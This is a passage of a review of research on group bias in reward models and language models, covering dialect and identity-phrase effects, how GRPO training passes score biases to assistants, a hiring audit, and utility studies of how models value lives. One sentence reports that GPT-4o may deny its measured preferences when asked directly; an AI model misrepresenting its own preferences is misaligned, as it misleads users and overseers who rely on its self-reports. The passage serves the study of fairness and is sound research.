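Overall match with people depended mainly on which reward model was tested. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to match the same groups best, and came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order of groups and 0 means no relation. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and almost zero for US citizenship (0.05).

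A reward model's scores can match a group's opinions without favouring its members. A model that scores replies about taxes the way southerners would might still score an application from Georgia no higher than one from Maine. The method could also produce part of the pattern, because if a model's scores for the possible replies barely differ, the percentages come out nearly even, and the closest match will be a group whose members disagree.

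Elle tested three ways of telling a reward model whose view to take, such as instructing it to answer as if it were female. A developer might use these to correct for an unrepresentative panel. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the instruction. On a test of stereotypes, the instructions made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. The method may fail because a reward model learns to predict which answer readers will pick, not to follow instructions.

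### The texts they compare

Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train reward models, and tested whether 17 such models handled it worse than mainstream American English. They took 1,843 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better, and used automatic rules to rewrite the questions and answers in African American English. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

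All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often when the text was rewritten in African American English. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model had correctly favoured a refusal to a question about a PIN, but after the rewriting it favoured an answer that gave the PIN as 1234. The models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the rewritten ones, even when the question was in African American English.

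The results were less clear for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English, nine to African American English, and two to neither. These texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, so the models may have been scoring an unfamiliar kind of input. But some of the penalty on the automatically rewritten texts may have been for awkward text. When speakers of the dialect rated the output of one of the two rewriting tools on its own, they gave it only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

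It is also unclear which dialect an assistant should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. Picking the worse answer because someone wrote in a dialect is more clearly harmful than replying in standard English.

In other cases, the training comparisons contain a cue that the model relies on too heavily. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on comments from Reddit forums, treating upvotes as readers' preferences. They copied an answer, put "I am a woman." before one copy and "I am a man." before the other, and compared the scores. A model trained on a legal-advice forum scored the woman's copy higher 90% of the time, and scored it above a copy with no self-description 99% of the time.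 Copies with "I am black." scored higher than copies with "I am white." in 79% of cases.

These percentages show how often one copy won, but not by how much. Since the two copies are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for one phrase could make the copy with that phrase win every time. Kumar and colleagues therefore also put the phrases before answers of different quality. The legal-advice model normally scored the better of two answers higher 79% of the time. When only the worse answer began "I am a woman.", this fell to about 61%. In a model trained on a human-resources forum, putting the man's phrase before the better answer and the woman's before the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

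A reward model can thus rank a worse answer higher because of a statement about group membership, without having any feelings about the group. But this doesn't establish an intrinsic group preference. The model judges quality imperfectly and may have learned that comments with such statements tend to get upvotes, in which case it uses the statement as a predictor, much as the first employer used an address. The models trained on Reddit scored answers with any self-description above answers with none. This suggests that part of the bonus was for sounding personal, though that wouldn't explain why answers scored higher when the self-description was of a woman than when it was of a man.

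The direction of the bias depended on the training data. In models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers, the copy without a self-description usually scored higher than the gendered ones, and the copy with "I am white." tended to score higher than the one with "I am black." Kumar and colleagues suggest that statements of human identity looked out of place in machine-written text.

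The researchers reduced the problem by making three copies of each training comparison and putting randomly chosen self-descriptions before the answers, so that the phrases no longer helped to predict which answer people had preferred. The phrases' effect on accuracy fell substantially, with little loss of general performance. Training with phrases about race also helped somewhat with phrases about gender. But developers need to know roughly which cue to randomise, and a surname or a turn of phrase is harder to isolate than a fixed sentence.

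Efforts to make models harmless may introduce a different bias. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit, and each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 to score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues report that the models systematically undervalued references to groups such as Black people, Jews and homosexuals. One model gave high scores to "love" and "wonder" but ranked "blacks" near the bottom, close to "killers" and "massacres".

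Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of harmlessness training. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in hateful answers, and readers reject those answers, a model may learn to mark down the names as well as the hatred, even if the readers meant well. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data. A single word's score is also weak evidence of how a model would score a whole letter. The word "pathologist" had the same score as "blacks", which does not show that the model is prejudiced against pathologists.

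The ten models also tended to overvalue common tokens, so a rare surname might lower a score whatever group it suggests.

### The model underneath

Developers usually make a reward model by adding a part that outputs a score to an existing language model, then training it on comparisons. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the base model learned from its text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this survives. They studied words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words for communion, such as "love" and "friends", using ten released reward models and 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing. On the positive versions, models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher.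 The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference.

Released models differ in many ways besides their base, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from a Llama model and a Gemma model and used identical comparisons and training settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to close most of the gap.

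Reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another team trained reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the gap between Llama and Gemma remained large. That team designed its method to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved the model's values too.

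This is good evidence that a base model can influence a learned objective even when the readers and their choices stay the same. It isn't evidence about groups, since neither "success" nor "love" refers to one. Such a difference could become a group bias if, for example, the assistant read reference letters that described men more often in terms of success and women more often in terms of kindness.

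Kumar and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about self-descriptions. Before reward training, their base models had different preferences. One strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", for example, and another did the reverse. After training on the same Reddit data, their preferences became similar, which suggests that the data mattered more than the base model. The two findings may be compatible, because the Reddit comparisons probably contained a strong and consistent cue about personal statements, which could override what the models had learned before. If a dataset contains few cues about agency and communion, the base model's tendencies would be more likely to persist. Neither team tested this explanation.

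### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

StereoSet, a widely used test of stereotypes, gives the start of a short text and three ways to continue it. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", the options are that he is probably a terrorist, that he is a pacifist, and an unrelated sentence about a dog. Among the models Elle tested, mostly in 2024, two preferred the stereotyped option. Three others showed no preference among the three options, which seems to reflect a failure to follow the text more than fairness. One of those three, Beaver, tended to choose stereotyped answers in BBQ, the test of answers to single questions that Wu and colleagues compared with their hiring game.

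Studying more capable models makes it easier to rule out simple incompetence. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models and looked closely at five that did well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. For one of the five, Skywork-8B, their results convert to these percentages:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotyped sentence scored higher |
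|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total is close to the 50% that a model with no preference would get, but only because the model favoured stereotypes about gender and profession and avoided those about race. The figure for religion comes from too few pairs to be reliable. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly avoided them.

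Models that scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. Across the 24 models with published scores, the rank correlation between score and avoidance of stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender, though the gender figure isn't quite statistically significant. The negative correlation seems to come from mixing two kinds of model. Eleven of the 24 were language models that developers had trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and these showed little preference either way on gender. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation for gender was 0.18, which is also not significant.

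The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same base-model family, so they don't show that improving a reward model makes it fairer. Some families have both higher benchmark scores and fewer racial stereotypes, so a developer who improves a model's score without changing its base may see no change in stereotyping. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, a 2025 study of eight leading reward models, found pervasive unfairness between groups and suggested that better models were fairer. With only eight models, differences between families would be hard to rule out as the explanation.

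Different tests of the same model can also give different impressions. ArmoRM-8B scored the gender-stereotyped sentence higher in about two thirds of StereoSet pairs, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ only in pronouns, it scored the "she" version higher than the "he" version 51% of the time. These results need not conflict, because a model that scored "she" higher for nurses and "he" higher for engineers could still average near 50% on WinoGender while rewarding stereotypes.

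Changes in prompt wording are a more serious problem because they alter the result of a single test. InternLM2-7B scored the anti-stereotyped sentence higher in 59% of StereoSet pairs, but adding an explicit instruction to continue the text lowered this to 45%. On WinoGender, a similar instruction raised Skywork-8B's share for "she" from 27% to 39%. An auditor who used only one version of either test could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a stable property of the model.

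Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model less useful. Without the extra instruction, InternLM2-7B ranked an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped but coherent one 56% of the time. The other four models preferred the coherent sentence at least 87% of the time. InternLM2-7B's preference could also lead it to reject relevant answers to real questions.

### From a biased score to a biased agent

Most of these studies examined only the scores. Demir and colleagues also used a reward model to train language models, and compared the trained models' answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender. Auditing the scores can't replace such a test, because a bias in them may not carry over to the assistant. For example, Kumar and colleagues found a bonus for self-descriptions. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes, so a hiring assistant would receive this bonus only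 if it wrote something like "I am a woman," which it has little reason to do when giving advice. The bonus also concerns the identity of the answer's supposed writer, whereas discrimination in hiring concerns the applicant.

A biased score has a more direct effect when a firm uses the reward model to choose among finished answers. Suppose the assistant writes ten answers about Piotr, and the firm shows the employer the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores answers too low when they recommend interviewing people with foreign surnames, the employer may see a lukewarm answer even though the assistant also wrote a favourable one. The firm's system would then be choosing answers partly by the candidate's group, even though the assistant had not acquired any goal from the reward model.

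## What training against a reward model does to group treatment

Reinforcement learning changes what the assistant writes, whereas choosing among finished answers leaves the assistant unchanged. The effect of a biased score on its behaviour depends on the size of the bias and on how strongly training limits changes from the original model.

### From scores to answers

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for that answer. The usual method looks for the policy π with the highest value of

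average r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for each question add up to 1.

The formula is easy to derive when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability p₀, the new policy gives it with probability p, and A scores d points more than B. Shifting a little probability from B to A raises the average score at the rate d. It also raises the penalty, at the rate β times the change so far in the log odds of A, where the log odds are log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy is the one at which these two rates are equal:

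log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + d/β

Training therefore adds d/β to the log odds of the higher-scoring answer.

Suppose the hiring assistant initially recommends an interview half the time and gives a lukewarm answer the other half, whoever applies. The reward model scores the interview answer 0.5 points higher than the lukewarm one for Peter Newman's application and 0.5 points lower for Piotr Nowak's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.5-point advantage means that about 62% of readers picked the higher-scoring answer.

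| How often the interview answer wins or appears | Peter | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' choices | 62% | 38% |
| Trained assistant, β = 1 | 62% | 38% |
| Trained assistant, β = 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Trained assistant, β = 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At β = 1 the assistant reproduces the readers' split. As β falls, it exaggerates the split until it almost always makes the choice that the readers only mildly favored.

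Stronger optimisation doesn't always widen the gap. In the earlier example, 70% of readers picked the interview for Peter and 60% picked it for Piotr, so the interview answer led under both names. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training, it would recommend an interview 84% of the time for Peter and 69% for Piotr at β = 0.5, a wider gap than the readers'. At β = 0.1 the figures are 99.98% and 98.3%. Nearly everyone gets the recommendation, although Piotr would still get a lukewarm answer about once in 59 tries and Peter about once in 4,800. The extreme result in the table arises because the name reverses which answer scores higher.

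The penalty also limits how much unfairness training can add. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between groups can grow by at most √(2 · KL). In the case in the table, KL is 0.11 at β = 0.5, so the limit is 47 percentage points, and the actual gap is 46. At β = 0.1, KL is 0.65 and the limit is 114 points, which has no effect because a gap cannot exceed 100 points.

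### What cancels under GRPO

Many developers now use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The "group" in its name is a batch of answers to one question and has nothing to do with social groups. The policy writes several answers to the question, each answer gets a score rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the scores to advantages:

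Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch)

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

Suppose four answers about Piotr score 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.5, the standard deviation is 1.12, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model adds one point to every answer when the applicant is Peter, the same four answers score 3, 4, 5 and 6, but their advantages don't change. A constant bonus for one group's prompts therefore has no effect on what the assistant learns. The bonus also cancels in the exponential formula, because it scales the exponential term and Z by the same factor.

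Subtracting each batch's mean score doesn't change how the reward model ranks the answers, so a difference in ranking between applicants remains. If a warm letter scores highest when the applicant is Peter and a cautious one scores highest when he is Piotr, the assistant learns to write warmly about Peter and cautiously about Piotr.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny score difference count as much as a large one. Suppose a batch contains eight interview answers and eight lukewarm ones that are otherwise identical. Each interview answer gets an advantage of 1 whether it scores 0.5 points higher than the lukewarm ones or 0.005. Partly for this reason, and partly because GRPO's penalty works differently, Vojnovic and Yun show that its final policy does not follow the exponential formula. For two answers that start out equally likely, and very large batches, their analysis implies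 that at β = 0.5 the trained assistant would give the higher-scoring answer about 95% of the time, however small the difference in score. The exponential formula gives 73% for a difference of half a point.

Real answers also differ in length, accuracy and tone, which increases the standard deviation of the rewards. A small difference in reward that depends on the applicant's group therefore has only a small influence. But the penalty may do little to limit that influence. Vojnovic and Yun note that when β is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library, the final policy may mostly reflect the reward.

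### A training experiment with paired prompts

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues reported an experiment that followed a model through this kind of training. They began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model trained only to predict text, and taught it to answer questions using 10,000 prompts whose conversations never referred to a person. This gave them a starting model that treated groups almost alike.

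The researchers then built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in a description such as "black" or "white", or "female" or "male". One pair asks how to help a white or a black grandmother find a Medicare plan. Another language model, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts, labelled 1,737 of the pairs as cases where both versions should get the same answer. The main experiment used only these pairs for training.

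The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that scored identical answers higher under white and male prompts. It stayed fixed throughout. The researchers' test of it before training gave these figures:

| | White or black | Male or female |
|---|---|---|
| White or male prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Its average lead, for answers written to that prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
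| Its average lead, for answers written to the other prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The percentages mostly reflect a constant bonus of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts, which GRPO cancels. Apart from this bonus, the reward model scored answers about 0.09 points higher for race and 0.15 higher for gender when it scored them under the prompt they were written for. Demir and colleagues conclude that the reward model favours answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and GRPO can pass this preference on to the model being trained.

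They trained the model for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers to each prompt and a β of only 0.001. They repeated the training on four splits of the data, each time holding out a quarter of the prompts for testing. After training, the model's answers scored higher on a separate set of prompts that mentioned no one, so the model had become more helpful by the reward model's standard.

It had also become less even-handed on three measures. DiscrimEval asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers used 70 of its scenarios, varying the person's race and sex and keeping their age at 30. Difference Awareness asks multiple-choice questions about when groups should be treated differently, and 698 of the questions they used call for equal treatment. Of the five models they trained, the one trained with ordinary GRPO had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval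 and the lowest accuracy on those 698 questions.

Three language models scored open-ended answers on whether the advice, assumed ability and tone would be the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoided unnecessary remarks about the person's race or sex. Ordinary GRPO lowered all four scores.

The published examples show little apparent dislike. After ordinary GRPO, the model gave general advice about a white grandmother's Medicare plan, but for a black grandmother it recommended "culturally competent" support and warned of disparities in care. When asked about the schooling of a typical female chef, it brought up plant-based cuisine. It recommended a data-visualisation assignment to male students as preparation for careers in technology and to female students as a chance to show creativity.

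These are group-sensitive choices, and some are plain stereotypes. They don't show an intrinsic group preference, because the reward model rewarded tailoring and nobody tested whether the assistant would continue if tailoring lowered its reward. But the tendency did extend beyond the training prompts, since training rewarded advice and the gap on DiscrimEval is in yes-or-no decisions.

By contrast, every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, was less biased than the starting model on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a stereotype test. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the training had made the model fairer.

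### Four countermeasures

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of making the assistant respond alike to both prompts in a pair. One of them, Response Matching, penalizes differences in the assistant's next-word probabilities between the two prompts. It performed well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open answers, which tended to begin alike and then diverge. For instance, when asked about the role of a change-management executive, the model made gender inclusion part of the job for a woman but not for a man.

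Reward Symmetrization averages an answer's score under its own prompt with the score of the same answer under the other prompt, after a program has swapped words such as "he" and "she". An answer that scores well for only one group gets a lower score, but the method doesn't penalise the difference itself, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 under both. The trained model used fewer stereotypes, but it added whole paragraphs about race or gender that nobody had asked for. The researchers suspect that such paragraphs score well under both prompts.

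In Reward Expectation Matching, the training tries to bring the average scores of the two sets of answers together. If μ and μ′ are the averages, it minimises

½(μ − μ′)²

The method's drawback is that it treats a constant bonus as a difference in quality. If two sets of equally good answers average 3.24 under the white prompt and 3.00 under the black one, the method changes the answers in order to remove the 0.24-point bonus.

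A modified version, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. The reward model scores the answers written for a woman under the woman's prompt. The program then changes the answers written for a man to refer to a woman, and the reward model scores them under that prompt too, so any bonus attached to the prompt applies to both sets. The model trained this way got the best scores from the judges, and its remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and unrequested comments.

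All four methods reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO on the prompts that mentioned nobody, so limiting the bias did not reduce general quality much. The bias still grew under each method, but more slowly. With Reward Expectation Matching, the final gap on DiscrimEval was far larger than the starting model's. Doubling the strength of the correction in the modified version narrowed the gap but also lowered the reward, the accuracy on Difference Awareness and the judges' scores.

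A more realistic training mixture included prompts where group membership should affect the answer, such as a request for notable female filmmakers. With this mixture, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching still improved the judges' scores, but its gap on DiscrimEval was as large as with ordinary GRPO. It also got fewer Difference Awareness questions right when the correct answer was to treat groups differently.

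### Whether the reward caused the bias

The reward probably contributed to the bias. The five models had the same starting point and training prompts, but how much bias they developed depended on the objective. The change in scores also fits this explanation. Before training, answers written for one group scored about the same under that group's prompt as converted answers written for the other group. After ordinary GRPO, the answers written for the prompt's group scored higher.

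However, the experiment did not include a reward model that ignored group descriptions, so the researchers could not measure how much bias develops under such a model. Because bias grew under all four countermeasures, part of the growth may have had a cause other than the reward model's use of group descriptions.

The starting model is one possible cause. Demir and colleagues describe it as invariant and unhelpful, and a model that gives everyone vague advice will treat everyone much alike. Almost any training that makes its answers more specific gives them more room to differ between groups. The DiscrimEval measure may add to this problem because it compares log odds. If a model's log odds of answering yes are 0.2 for one group and 0.1 for the other, and training triples both by making the model more decisive, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, even though group membership has no more influence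 relative to other factors than before.

The training prompts were also unusual because every one in the main experiment mentioned race or sex. People asking about Medicare for their grandmother, for example, seldom mention that she is white, and a model could reasonably take such a detail as a request for tailored advice. Fewer prompts mention a group in ordinary post-training, so the reward model's preference for tailoring would have fewer chances to influence the policy.

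The experiment used one small model and one reward model, both built on Qwen, so it is also unclear how far the results generalise. The judges are another weak point. All three gave the same score 81% of the time on answers that should not vary by group, but most scores were near the top of the scale, where agreement by chance is common. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged only 0.26. Averaging over many answers reduces random error, but not any prejudice the three judges share.

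The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that optimising against this reward model made this assistant's choices more sensitive to group membership. It is much weaker evidence about how large the effect is in commercial assistants.

### Base and post-trained models in a hiring test

Comparing released models before and after their full post-training covers more models but gives weaker evidence about the cause. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) makes this comparison for ten openly available models from ten developers, including Google, IBM and Alibaba.

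Each model read a job vacancy and two short profiles and chose one applicant to interview. The profiles listed a job title, a degree, a school with a graduation year, and some skills. For one applicant, the researchers varied only the name and graduation year. The names were associated with black or white men or women, and the years suggested an age below 35 or above 45. The researchers covered 76 occupations and gave each version of each model 121,600 prompts.

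Post-training made the models better at selecting on qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant's title, degree and skills fitted the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. But the base models also chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and post-training widened that gap by 3.6 points. It reduced older applicants' chances relative to younger ones in eight of the ten models. In IBM's Granite 4, the disadvantage grew from zero to 10 points.

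Post-training can also reduce bias, as the results for race show. In Google's Gemma 3, the disadvantage for Black applicants shrank from 7.1 points in the base version to 0.2 points after post-training. In Granite 4, a disadvantage of 6.5 points became an advantage of 1.0. These two models account for nearly all of the average change in race bias. Gender bias increased in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

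A base model that hardly responds to anything will show little bias, so the comparison has some of the same difficulty as the experiment with the unhelpful starting model. The base version of Granite 4 barely responded to applicants' skills and didn't respond to their age. It did respond to their names, so general unresponsiveness can't explain all of its results.

The disadvantage for older applicants could also be statistical discrimination rather than an intrinsic group preference. If someone who graduated in 1996 and someone who graduated in 2016 both have the title "project engineer", an employer might guess that the older person's career has progressed slowly or that their skills are out of date. The profiles are too short to rule out such guesses.

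Bone and colleagues traced the age bias through the post-training of one model, Olmo, whose developer, AllenAI, publishes intermediate versions:

| Version of Olmo | Disadvantage for older applicants |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.1 points |
| After training on example answers | 10.1 points |
| After direct training on comparisons | 9.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 9.3 points |

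The increase came when Olmo was trained on example answers, before any training on comparisons or rewards. Its selection on qualifications also improved most at this stage. Demir and colleagues excluded this source of bias by choosing example conversations that never referred to people. Their results are therefore compatible with Olmo's, but Olmo's show that a bias that appears after post-training need not come from a learned objective. Results from one model can't establish how common this is. Bone and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, which traced cognitive biases in language models mainly to their pretraining text and less to later tuning.

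Post-training also made the ten models agree more often. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from agreement unrelated to race, sex or age, probably about who was better qualified. But with the post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Applying elsewhere after a biased rejection helps less if other employers use models with the same bias.

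### Fairness constraints on the reward model

If a reward model can pass on a bias, developers might correct it before it trains anything. Choi and colleagues add a fairness condition to the training of the reward model itself. Their method minimises

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (violation of the fairness condition)

The weight λ increases while the reward model violates the condition, which increases the penalty for further violations. The three conditions tested were demographic parity, equalised odds and one labelled counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity requires the reward model to give the answers that readers preferred about the same average probability of winning across groups of comparisons. Equalised odds applies this requirement separately to comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly. Counterfactual fairness applies it within categories such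 as age bands and, despite its name, doesn't involve a counterfactual swap.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human comparisons grouped by demographic attributes, and used them to pick answers to BBQ's questions. On ambiguous questions, where the text does not support either person as the answer, the bias scores were:

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
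|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points. But these changes are measured against the original language models. A reward model trained on the same data without a fairness condition would have been a better baseline, because training on PRISM might reduce bias by itself. The results also come from using the reward model to choose among given answers, so they don't show what an assistant would learn from it. The assistant trained by Demir and colleagues appeared to improve on BBQ, the same test, while its open answers got worse.

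Developers can also apply the penalty when training the policy. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version of PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO developed, that penalises disparities between agents in the rewards they have received and the rewards they can expect. This suits simulations in which the agents gain or lose. The hiring assistant's reward measures how well its answers score, not how applicants fare, so a developer would have to measure applicants' outcomes separately.

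Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a policy trained on a constrained reward model will be at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained model, apart from a small error. This guarantee is limited by what the fairness condition measures. Suppose 62% of readers prefer the interview answer for Peter and 62% prefer the lukewarm answer for Piotr, as in the first table. A reward model that learns both preferences accurately agrees with the readers equally often for each applicant, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. An assistant trained on it at β = 0.5 would still recommend an interview for Peter 73% of the time and for Piotr 27%. The condition rules out a reward model that is less accurate on one group's comparisons, but it can allow one that learns the readers' bias equally well for both. To find that bias, a developer would have to swap the names and see whether the ranking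 of the answers changed.

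## Tests of group preferences in released language models

Outside researchers can test a released language model by swapping the names in a question, without seeing its reward model or knowing its training objectives. If the name affects the model's choice, that alone doesn't show a preference between groups. A preference should also persist when details unrelated to the groups change, just as someone who prefers tea to coffee usually picks tea whether the menu lists it first or second.

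### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from terminal illness or saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The study presented each pair in both orders and used the answers to estimate how likely each model was to pick one outcome over the other.

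They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model favours an outcome, to each outcome. If outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. If both variances are 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 84% and no lead gives 50%. The method resembles the fitting of a reward model, except that the choices come from the language model and not from paid readers.

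The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with questions in seven languages, added typing errors, different labels for the options, and long extracts of software code before the question. The two models' utilities changed little.

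To compare groups, they varied the number of lives at stake. For each country X they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a, then N American lives are worth one Japanese life when

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the US) / a)

For GPT-4o, the answer was about 10. The model valued American lives less than Chinese lives and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives, and it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having these preferences when asked directly.

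The exchange rate between lives in two countries depends on the slope a as well as on the gap in b, so a ratio of ten does not necessarily show extreme favouritism. Suppose the gap is 0.46. If a is 0.5, the exchange rate is 2.5 to one. If a is 0.2, meaning that the model's choices depend less on how many people are saved, the same gap gives a rate of ten to one. A model that is poor at weighing numbers can therefore appear to value some lives far less than others. Testers could check for this by offering the model the implied trade directly, first with nine Americans against one Japanese person and then with eleven Americans against one.

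These choices are group-sensitive, because only the nationality and the number of people differ. They do not establish an intrinsic group preference, because the questions leave out each patient's age, income and access to treatment. A model might pick the Pakistani patient because it guesses that the American has other ways to get help, or the Japanese patient because people in Japan live longer. Neither guess explains the whole order, but a tester would have to supply the missing facts to rule out such reasons. The ratio does show how many lives the model would give up to make its choice, but those lives are imaginary and the model loses no reward.

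### Order, neutral answers and the task at hand

A forced choice can also make a preference look firmer than it is. Suppose a model picks Japan 100% of the time when Japan is listed first, but only 20% of the time when it is listed second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, which looks like a mild preference for Japan, although the order affects the answer far more than the country does. Averaging cancels out a general habit of answering "A", but it hides how many answers depended on that habit.

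One remedy is to let the model decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, which forced comparisons had hidden. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the values it endorsed and the choices it made in moral dilemmas was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the values test allowed neutral answers, which removed the weak comparisons.

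The study did not ask about social groups, but the same problem applies to them. If a model calls Japanese and American lives equal when that answer is allowed, and picks Japan when forced to choose, its leaning may only be a way to break ties. But developers train models to answer sensitive questions tactfully, so "equal" may be learned politeness. To find out what the model will do, testers have to look at tasks where it must allocate something.

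Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with the models' choices when given the question without a writing task. The models reasoned briefly before they answered. In one experiment, they compared pairs of countries from a set of 15 on questions such as which has cooler people or better "vibes". Even when the setting stayed the same, about a fifth of the answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the countries, and the researchers left those answers out of the main analysis.

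Changing the task still shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. This explains why Mazeika and colleagues, who mostly changed the form of the question, found stable answers, while Trhlik and colleagues, who changed the task, found unstable ones.

The direction of the favouritism also depended on the task. Compared with their average, all five models leaned more towards richer countries (the "Global North") when they answered the bare question, and more towards poorer ones (the "Global South") when they wrote the video script. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues, which put 20.3 million comparisons to GPT-4o mini using only the bare question, found a consistent preference for the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues found that three of their five models, from French, Chinese and American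 developers, leaned towards the Global South on matters of taste.

The two older findings are also hard to combine into one attitude. According to Kerche and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated richer places more highly, and its answers differed from GPT-4o's in less than 3% of cases. Yet GPT-4o valued an American life less than a Pakistani one. A model may have learned which places people admire from travel writing and which people need help from writing about aid, but neither habit amounts to liking or disliking a country in general.

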